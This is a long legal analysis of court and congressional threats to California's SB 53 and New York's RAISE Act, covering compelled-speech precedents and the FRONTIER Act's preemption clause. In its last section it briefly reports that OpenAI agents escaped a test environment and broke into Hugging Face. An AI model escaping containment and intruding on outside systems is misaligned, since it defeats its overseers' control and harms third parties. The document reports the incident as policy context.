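A developer could ask a court to strike down SB 53 without any action by Congress. Executive Order 14365 points to the two main arguments it could use, that the law burdens interstate commerce and that it compels speech. The commerce argument looks weak against both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The speech argument is a serious threat to some of the duties in these laws, and two recent cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, help show which ones.

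### The Commerce Clause after the pork case

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from it a limit on state laws that applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Under this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a company can challenge a state law for discriminating against out-of-state businesses, controlling conduct beyond the state's borders, or burdening interstate trade far more than its local benefits justify.

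Courts strike down nearly every law that favours local businesses over outsiders, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act classify developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of location. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 mostly burdens the state's own companies.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court greatly weakened the argument that a state law is unconstitutional because it affects conduct in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state raises few pigs, so almost all of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states, and all nine Justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch noted in his opinion that many ordinary state laws affect conduct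 elsewhere, and he treated the older cases the producers relied on as cases about discrimination against out-of-state commerce. He left room for objections to a law that directly regulates dealings entirely outside the state.

The balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law that treats everyone alike can still be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point by five votes to four, and the majority did not agree on why. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral concern for pigs. Six Justices still accepted some form of balancing, so the test survives, but a challenger has to show a substantial burden before a court will apply it.

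Industry lawyers still argue that state laws burden interstate commerce. In its suit against Colorado, xAI supported this claim by noting that it had no offices there and was headquartered in Palo Alto, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). It could object similarly to a New York or Illinois law, but hardly to a California one. Business groups that challenged California's climate disclosure laws also claimed a burden on interstate commerce, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes. The trial judge dismissed that claim in February 2025, and the later appeal concerned free speech.

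A developer challenging New York's law would probably make roughly the pork producers' argument. It would say that it trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly assess the model's bioweapons capability for New York alone, so New York's rules end up governing its work everywhere. The producers made a similar claim about separating California's pork from the rest, and they lost. They also faced the cost of rebuilding barns, whereas the leading developers already write safety frameworks. Preventing a mass killing is a weightier benefit than addressing voters' moral concerns about the treatment of pigs, though a developer could fairly reply that nobody has shown that publishing a framework prevents one.

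The argument would be stronger if two states imposed duties so contradictory that no company could comply with both, but California and New York have avoided that so far. A company with no business in California might also object that SB 53, unlike New York's law, is not limited to models with some connection to the state, though it is hard to think of a frontier developer that does no business there.

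### How courts review required disclosures

The result of a compelled-speech challenge depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for a law that dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
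- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, under *Central Hudson* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
- Deferential review applies to required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech, under *Zauderer* (1985). The disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial interest without being unduly burdensome, and most such laws survive.

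A state therefore wants the court to treat its required disclosure as commercial speech. The core of that category is speech that does no more than propose a transaction, such as an advertisement. Required disclosures fit this definition badly, since companies usually make them to comply with the law. The Ninth Circuit therefore also counts speech that communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. Its most important recent decision on the subject, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), concerned an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret. The court held that the reports were commercial speech and that the reporting duty passed intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

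California lost two cases in the same court in 2024. In one, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the state had required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The court thought a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies were not. It applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement probably failed.

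*NetChoice v. Bonta* involved a California law that looks more like SB 53. The law required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children and on their plans to reduce them. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the court held that the reports were not commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful content. A developer could fairly say that a frontier safety framework also opines on a risk and explains how to mitigate it. However, the children's law depended on what counts as harmful content, which raises a censorship concern that reporting on pathogen risks does not.

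Courts might not apply deferential review even to laws that compel only commercial speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit later upheld a required notice about radiation from mobile phones, but courts have struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about whether an AI model might escape human control, so a developer could call almost any disclosure on that subject controversial.

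### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. According to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI argued that the law destroyed its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak, and that consumers care far more about how well a product performs than about its datasets. xAI also argued that the law was too vague.

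Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his decision at length. He thought the training data summaries required by the law were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might reasonably ask whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that the law aimed to root out bias and so influence what its models say, but Bernal found no such plan in the text. The remark about bias that xAI relied on came from a union federation that supported the bill.

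Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny. He was inclined to think the information was factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had made little use of deferential review outside misleading advertising. Intermediate scrutiny allows a court to ask whether the state demanded more information than it needed. Bernal wanted more evidence before deciding that question, and concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but had not shown that it was likely to win.

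On appeal, xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It also argued that the Oregon drug-pricing case was different because drug companies report to an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers publish their training-data summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules, replied in a brief supporting California that the Oregon agency publishes the reports anyway. The nonprofit compared the summaries to an ingredient label and noted that xAI had compared training data to ingredients in its own trade-secret argument.

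Free-speech organisations sometimes support required disclosures. According to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute supported AB 2013 because a few companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had backed the challenge in *X Corp.* because it saw a danger to news organisations' editorial independence. The dataset summary that AB 2013 requires is much further from an editor's judgment than the hate-speech report at issue in *X Corp.*

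The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

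xAI is challenging AB 2013 only as it applies to xAI, so a win would not by itself release other developers. The reasoning could spread much further, because trial courts across the Ninth Circuit would have to follow it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported fears that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the nonprofit's brief, expected the courts to lean towards California.

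A win for California might not help SB 53 much either. If the judges uphold AB 2013 because dataset summaries are facts about a product, California could cite the ruling to defend the parts of SB 53 that require similar facts. It would still have to justify requiring a company to predict catastrophic risks.

### The climate ruling of 9 November

The climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is more useful for judging SB 53 because the court had to separate facts from predictions. California passed two climate disclosure laws for large companies in 2023. SB 253, written by Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers, customers and others outside the company. SB 261 requires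 companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges upheld SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 emissions reporting duties for now. They treated the emissions figures as commercial speech because the figures are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's views on climate policy. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether deferential review was available. They also relied on studies showing that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where such reporting was mandatory.

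The same judges found the Scope 3 reporting requirement probably unconstitutional because other companies' emissions were too loosely connected to the reporting company's own business. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), California had no evidence that mandatory Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The court held that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional as a whole. The reports the law requires call for "subjective ideological assessments" and make companies answer what the court called a "speculative and contested policy question". The court applied strict scrutiny and thought California could have tried something less intrusive, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure.

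Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked even the Scope 1 and 2 duties, reasoning that emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful (National Law Review, 2026). If a higher court adopted that view, SB 53 would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, since its main purpose is to protect the public, not to inform investors.

The ruling is preliminary, so the trial court still has to decide the merits and whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. Requests for a rehearing were due by 23 November. *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (The Dispute Index, 2026), updated that day, lists no events after the ruling, so it is unclear whether either side asked for a rehearing.

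SB 261 also shows how quickly a court can suspend a disclosure duty. The first reports were due on 1 January 2026, but six weeks earlier the Ninth Circuit suspended the law in *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025), a two-sentence order that gave no reasons. A company that had prepared its report early had spent money on a duty that never took effect. The same could happen to a developer preparing for the RAISE Act's start date, though nobody appears to have asked a court to suspend that law.

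The Supreme Court may change the rules for all of these cases. The drug industry's association, PhRMA, has asked it to review the Oregon ruling. One question is whether intermediate scrutiny applies whenever a state aims to fill gaps in public knowledge about a specific product, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) claims that no other federal appeals court has adopted such a rule. On 22 June the Justices asked for the federal government's opinion, which they do in only about a dozen cases a term, according to Morgan's *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026). The administration has told its agencies to look for unconstitutional state disclosure laws, and it will now advise the Court on whether to hear the challenge to Oregon's. If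 the Court takes the case, it might not rule until 2028.

### SB 53 duty by duty

No court appears to have ruled on SB 53. The table below therefore uses *Sanchez* and the two 2024 cases to estimate how easily a developer could challenge each duty as compelled speech in the Ninth Circuit.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Fact or judgment | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts in the release report | The public | Fact | Low |
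| Incident reports | The state | Mostly fact | Fairly low |
| Publishing a safety framework | The public | The company's own policies, with some judgment | Moderate |
| Risk assessment summaries at release | The public | Test results and prediction | High |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | The state | Mostly prediction | Fairly high |
| Following the framework | Nobody | Conduct | Low if the duty to write one survives |
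| Ban on false statements about risk | Nobody | Truthfulness of what the company chooses to say | Low |
| Whistleblower protection | Mainly employees | Conduct | Very low |

The basic release report includes a model's release date, languages and intended uses. These facts about a product on sale are at least as plain as the dataset summaries required by AB 2013. A court that struck down the reporting requirement would endanger many ordinary product labeling requirements.

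An incident report is also mostly factual, like a company's report of its own emissions. For example, it might state that somebody stole a model's weights and that people died as a result. A developer needs more judgment to decide whether a model's deceptive behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports go to the state in confidence, so customers do not use them to choose products, and a developer could argue that they are therefore not commercial speech.

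The safety framework is harder to classify. California can argue that it describes the company's own policies, which the court in *X Corp.* thought might be commercial speech. A developer can answer that SB 53 makes it adopt such policies even if it had none, and organise them around the state's definition of catastrophic risk. An executive who dismisses the risk of AI catastrophe would still have to publish an account of how the company monitors for one. The framework's statements of opinion, such as the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, are more open to challenge than its statements of fact, such as whether the company uses outside assessors.

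Risk assessments look most like the reports under SB 261. A developer has to estimate whether its model could contribute to an event that has never happened, despite great uncertainty about how attackers would behave. A summary of the assessment might also commit the developer to a view on a politically contested subject, especially if it covers loss of human control. Under current Ninth Circuit law, the outcome of a challenge to the risk assessment requirement is uncertain.

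### The state's best reply

California's best answer is that SB 53 requires a company to disclose the risks its own product poses to other people, whereas SB 261 requires a company to disclose the risks climate change poses to its business. Manufacturers routinely have to disclose the dangers of what they sell, and the judges in *Sanchez* upheld the emissions disclosures partly because they resemble product warnings. A risk assessment for a new model also contains facts. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of growing a pathogen, the company can report that result without taking a side in a political argument. SB 53 does not dictate a conclusion, so a developer may write that the danger is negligible if it honestly thinks so.

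The reply is weaker on the connection with a sale. Commercial speech is supposed to inform people about transactions, but misuse safeguards mainly benefit potential victims who buy nothing from the developer. California can point out that business customers and investors care whether a developer might face ruinous lawsuits. Some precedent also supports disclosures that protect outsiders. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), which the nonprofit's brief cites, the Second Circuit upheld labels telling people that lamps contained mercury and how to dispose of them safely. Much of the benefit went to people other than the buyer. The Second Circuit covers New York, so the decision would be especially useful in defending the RAISE Act.

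California could also argue that filing a document with the state is different from publishing it. A company that files a confidential report does not have to tell its customers anything it disagrees with, and governments routinely collect such reports from drug makers, airlines and banks. This argument helps most with incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use.

Confidentiality does not exempt a report from First Amendment scrutiny, though. The children's risk reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were confidential too, and the court still applied the First Amendment because the state was making businesses write them. Confidential filing may help California more as a fallback. If a court blocked the publication of risk assessments, the legislature could require developers to send them to the state instead, which would make the law considerably easier to defend as narrowly tailored.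 But customers and outside researchers would no longer see the assessments.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have an unusually good case that its interest is compelling, since SB 53 is meant to prevent mass deaths. It would have more trouble showing that disclosure prevents them. The studies of falling emissions helped save part of SB 253, but there is no comparable evidence yet for safety frameworks. California's finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily could also hurt its case, because the judges in *Sanchez* named voluntary disclosure as a less intrusive option. The state would have to stress its other finding, that those voluntary publications were inconsistent and sometimes insufficient.

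### What would remain without the disclosure duties

The outcome would depend on whether a court objected to the duty to publish these documents or to the duty to write them. If it blocked only publication, the severability clause could preserve the duties to write and follow a framework. The developer in the earlier example that exempted a big customer from its classifier would still be breaking the law, but outsiders would have a much harder time finding out.

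If the court also struck down the duty to write a framework, the duty to follow one would have little effect. A company without a framework would have nothing to follow, and a company that kept one voluntarily might argue that the law did not require it to comply with that framework. The ban on false statements would remain, but it would restrain only developers that chose to make statements.

The whistleblower protections would almost certainly survive because barring a company from punishing employees who report dangers regulates its conduct, not its speech. The monthly updates the company must give those employees are required speech, but they are private and concern the handling of a complaint. An engineer who discovered the exemption for the big customer could still warn the attorney general if it created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower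 protections of its own, so the main survivor there would be the registration duty, along with the incident reports if a court treated them as factual.

Dropping the original RAISE Act's safeguard duty and release ban probably made the law easier to challenge under the First Amendment, because those provisions regulated what developers did, not what they published. A developer might still have objected to a safeguard duty that forced it to block answers, much as xAI objected to retraining Grok for Colorado. That argument seems much weaker for instructions on making a pathogen than for a chatbot's views on racial justice.

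## Congress in 2026, from a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

Congress could displace most of SB 53 with one sentence, while a court would have to invalidate it one duty at a time. House members proposed three versions of that sentence between June and November 2026. Each version covered fewer state laws than the one before, but the second had no end date, which made it the most lasting threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

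### From the White House framework to the June draft

On 20 March the White House published the legislative recommendations that Executive Order 14365 had called for. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the main targets were state safety laws that require frontier developers to file reports or could hold them liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are laws of that kind. Congress would have to decide what federal duty, if any, would replace them. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

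Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, also drafted a national AI bill, but the bipartisan proposal came from the House. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking cybersecurity abilities. The two argued in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

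The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would have kept their general laws and their power over anything that happens when a company deploys a model or afterwards.

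The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) distinguishes state laws that the draft would "federalize" from those it would "preempt". It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as federalized, because the draft contained similar federal duties. It lists California's AB 2013 (the training-data law that xAI is challenging) and part of the state's AI watermarking law as preempted, and neither would have had a mandatory federal equivalent. The difference is smaller for California's attorney general than the terms suggest, because the state could no longer enforce its own statute in either case. But the draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal version of SB 53, so they would have kept an enforcement role that an ordinary ceiling removes.

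The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and hire federally licensed assessors to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. It authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would run the scheme, up from its current $15 million. It also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. If a user got past a developer's biology classifier, the developer might have had to report it before anyone was hurt, which neither California nor New York requires.

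The three-year freeze still provoked strong opposition. The 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress on 16 June predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their concern was reasonable, because "development" is a vague word. A state rule on how a chatbot talks to children concerns its use, but a company can often comply only by retraining the model, and it could then argue that the state was regulating development. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, also criticised the preemption clause, and the Democrats who led their party's House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

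### What Section 9(b) would displace

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July after seven weeks of talks with interested groups.

Its preemption clause, Section 9(b), is much narrower than the June version. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

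- disclosing information about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- audits and other outside checks on that work, including any registration a state requires as a condition of developing or releasing a model;
- reporting safety incidents to a government body.

These areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including New York's registration scheme, as the sponsors intended. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names both laws, and the Illinois law, as examples of what the clause targets. AB 2013 would probably survive this time, because the clause covers disclosures about a model's training only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

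California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they protect employees who report dangers and don't require a disclosure, audit or incident report from the developer. Their survival matters more than it did in June, since the sponsors left federal whistleblower protection out of the FRONTIER Act. An engineer in San Francisco could still rely on SB 53, while one in New York would have no protection under either the RAISE Act or the federal bill.

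The word "new" is ambiguous. A state might argue that it means obligations imposed after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. Or it might mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, so that California could keep enforcing any duty that matched federal law, as states can under the statutes on pesticide labels and medical devices. A developer would answer that Congress had no reason to bar states from enforcing laws unless it meant to include existing ones, and would cite the sponsors' summary. The developer would probably defeat the first reading, but many judges give little weight to such summaries, and Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence.

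Read literally, the clause also lets states impose rules more intrusive than SB 53. A duty to have adequate safeguards, or a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, regulates what a developer does, and none of the three areas covers that. New York could arguably bring back the tougher provisions that Hochul negotiated away, or require developers to use a biology classifier. A developer would object that such a rule obstructs the federal scheme of licensed assessors, and would cite a proviso in the savings clauses that preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they put no substantive obligations on developers. These objections might succeed, but it's odd that a bill meant to give developers one rulebook would stop states from requiring a report without clearly stopping them from requiring specific safeguards.

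In other respects the clause preempts state requirements that the bill does not replace. It prevents a state from requiring reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation", but the bill's own definition of a reportable incident no longer includes one. So nobody could require a developer to report that a user had defeated its classifier, unless actual harm or one of the other listed incidents followed. The part on incident reports also covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without mentioning catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that wording like this could displace state laws that protect patients and consumers.

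### The federal duties and the gap before they begin

In exchange, developers would take on federal duties that are in several ways stricter than the state ones. Every frontier developer would have to report theft of model weights or loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 covers these events only if they cause death or injury. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that secretly exempted a customer from its classifier for 100 days could owe $100 million. State attorneys general who opt in could sue to collect the fine.

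The heavier duties depend on both revenue and AI spending. A large developer is one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts the number of companies in that tier at roughly five.

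Companies in that top tier would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private assessor that would report at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. Neither state law contains such a test. After a bad report, the company would have to publish a redacted version and describe what it intends to do. The bill itself wouldn't require the company to make the recommended changes, though the Commerce Department could write regulations that do.

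If the danger is imminent, the assessor must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model. An initial order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. This process would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies have some reason to like that limit. The Institute for Law & AI argued that federal action against a frontier model under old statutes, without due process, is a problem Congress should fix.

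Some of the federal duties are looser than the state ones. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the federal bill penalises false statements only in three documents: the release report (if the developer knows the statement is false), the registration statement, and the report a top-tier company files after each assessment. The bill's list of subjects for a framework also omits the mitigations a developer applies, although later items refer back to "such mitigation". This looks like a drafting slip, which the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could repair by regulation.

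Timing is a more serious defect. Section 9(b) would apply from the day of enactment, but the duty to publish a framework and the yearly audits begin a year later. Commerce has 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and the top tier's assessments start a year after Commerce licenses the first assessor able to do the work. If Trump had signed the bill on 1 December 2026, developers would have owed no framework to California or the federal government until December 2027. Commerce would have had to open its reporting channels by about the end of May 2027, and federal incident reports and large developers' summaries of risk from internal use would have begun once it did. Before those channels opened, little would have replaced the state duties except the basic release report and the duty to warn law enforcement of imminent danger.

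The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June against enacting preemption before the evaluation methods and certified assessors exist. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Such a provision would be easy to draft, and it's hard to think of a good argument against it.

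Later administrations could also widen the gap, because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. As the thresholds rise, more developers fall outside the federal duties. Section 9(b) would still protect those developers, because it applies to anyone who builds an AI model, of whatever size.

| Proposal | State duty displaced | Federal duty added | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
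| White House framework, 20 March | Safety reporting by frontier developers | A "minimally burdensome" standard for Congress to write | For Congress to decide |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June | Laws on developing AI models, including most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed assessors, whistleblower protection | Preemption ends after three years |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on catastrophic risk | Frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits, licensed assessors for the top tier, emergency orders | No end date; preemption starts first |
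| Trahan's outline, 19 November | Only duties less protective than the federal ones | Much the same, with wider incident reporting and rules on AI that helps to build AI | Depends on text not yet released |

### A stricter state audit under a ceiling and under a floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month.

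Suppose New York passes an audit rule stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, requiring large developers to hire an auditor every six months instead of once a year. The auditor would have to try to break through the developer's biology classifier and keep copies of the results so that the state can check the auditor's work.

Under Section 9(b), New York could not enforce any of this. Audits are one of the three preempted areas, and no savings clause applies, because the rule targets AI developers specifically and doesn't concern children, state purchasing or businesses that only use AI. The state rule would end on the day of enactment, a year before the first federal audit. The largest companies would still eventually face an assessor every six months, but a developer below the top tier would be left with a yearly check on whether it had kept its own promises.

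Under Trahan's version, the six-monthly schedule and the attack on the classifier would almost certainly stand, because each only adds scrutiny and a developer can satisfy both governments by doing the extra work. The rule on copies is less secure, because the FRONTIER Act lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy or remove material, in order to protect public safety and trade secrets. New York would argue that its rule is more protective because the state can catch a careless auditor. The developer would argue that the federal rule is more protective because a terrorist would want to steal a record of successful attacks on a biology classifier. Both readings of "protective" are reasonable, so the word alone doesn't determine which rule would apply.

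The outcome also depends on whether a court compares whole rules or individual clauses. A court that weighs New York's audit rule as a whole would probably uphold it, including the copying requirement, but one that goes clause by clause might strike that requirement and keep the rest. The answer could also differ between companies. SB 53's large tier depends on revenue alone, so a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and modest spending on AI would have more obligations under California law than under federal law, while for a bigger spender the federal rules would be stricter. A federal minimum might displace much of SB 53, including its 15-day deadline for incident reports, because the federal rule is stricter.

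Trahan's outline leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective, a question Broadband Breakfast raised. The Commerce Department could decide, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does for real-estate settlements. But the new Under Secretary would answer to a President who has spent a year attacking state AI laws, and could gradually weaken the federal minimum through individual rulings. Courts would be more independent but much slower, and different appeals courts might disagree. A better arrangement would leave the decision to the courts but keep every state rule in force until a court finds it less protective. Delay would then burden developers, who have the money to litigate.

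Congress could avoid the test. At the 1 December panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave any direct clash to ordinary conflict preemption. A court would then ask whether a company can obey both laws, which judges know how to decide. In the audit example, the developer could obey both, since federal law permits it to restrict copying but doesn't require it to. The developer might still argue, as the carmaker did in *Geier*, that Congress had deliberately given it that choice, so the statute would need a sentence ruling out that argument.

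### What companies, advocates and state legislators want

Large developers mostly want national rules that bind everybody. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation on 9 September. That fits its support for the Illinois law, which Anthropic also backed. Neither company would have to change much to comply with the FRONTIER Act's framework duty, and a federal licence for assessors would spare them a different auditing regime in each state. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

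CCIA wants uniformity more than any particular rule. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in December that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country has a harmonised approach. A federal minimum would provide little uniformity, because every state could still add its own requirements. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, and the November version offers CCIA's members less.

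Butler's proposal shows that EPIC would accept a federal law that adopts the best state protections. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the clause. This suggests that much of the opposition in June was to the breadth of the freeze rather than to federal rules as such.

State legislators are harder to satisfy. Even Fiefia, who would leave catastrophic risk to Congress, told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit was in the June draft, though Keith reports the remark as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act. The July bill has no time limit, and Americans for Responsible Innovation complained about its absence. An end date would force Congress to revisit duties that may be outdated by 2030. Without one, states would remain preempted even if the federal rules proved useless.

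### Incidents, an accord and an election

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and a statement in the release from Trahan's office cited the escape as a reason to act. "This is a four-alarm fire," said Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, in the release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The incident made removing state laws without a federal replacement much harder to defend. It was also an awkward example for SB 53's supporters, because the law does not require developers to report an escape by itself if nobody is injured.

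Trump preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It therefore cannot preempt state law, and it isn't a contract, so it wouldn't trigger the clause in SB 53 that yields to federal contracts.

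The accord could still affect the debate in Congress. Opponents of a statute can say that the companies have already agreed to audits. Supporters can reply that companies willing to promise an audit publicly should not mind a law that requires one, and that companies abandon voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. The supporters' case seems stronger, particularly because the accord does not bind developers that decline to sign it.

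Democrats then won both chambers. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan published her outline 16 days after the vote, and she probably would not have offered a federal minimum if Republicans had kept the House. Politico, which Lau and colleagues cite, reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

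### The path to a federal law in 2027

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two committees. Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing in November and a combined package on the House floor in December.

The annual defence bill is the other vehicle for a late attempt at preemption, as it was in 2025. In November, the AI provisions that lawmakers were trying to attach to it concerned exports of advanced chips to China. A scandal at Nvidia strengthened that push, and both the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House supported adding chip restrictions. Lau and colleagues describe the effort at length and mention no preemption clause. Lawmakers could still add one before the final vote, but outgoing Republicans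 would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats, who will control both chambers within weeks, have no reason to provide those votes without large concessions.

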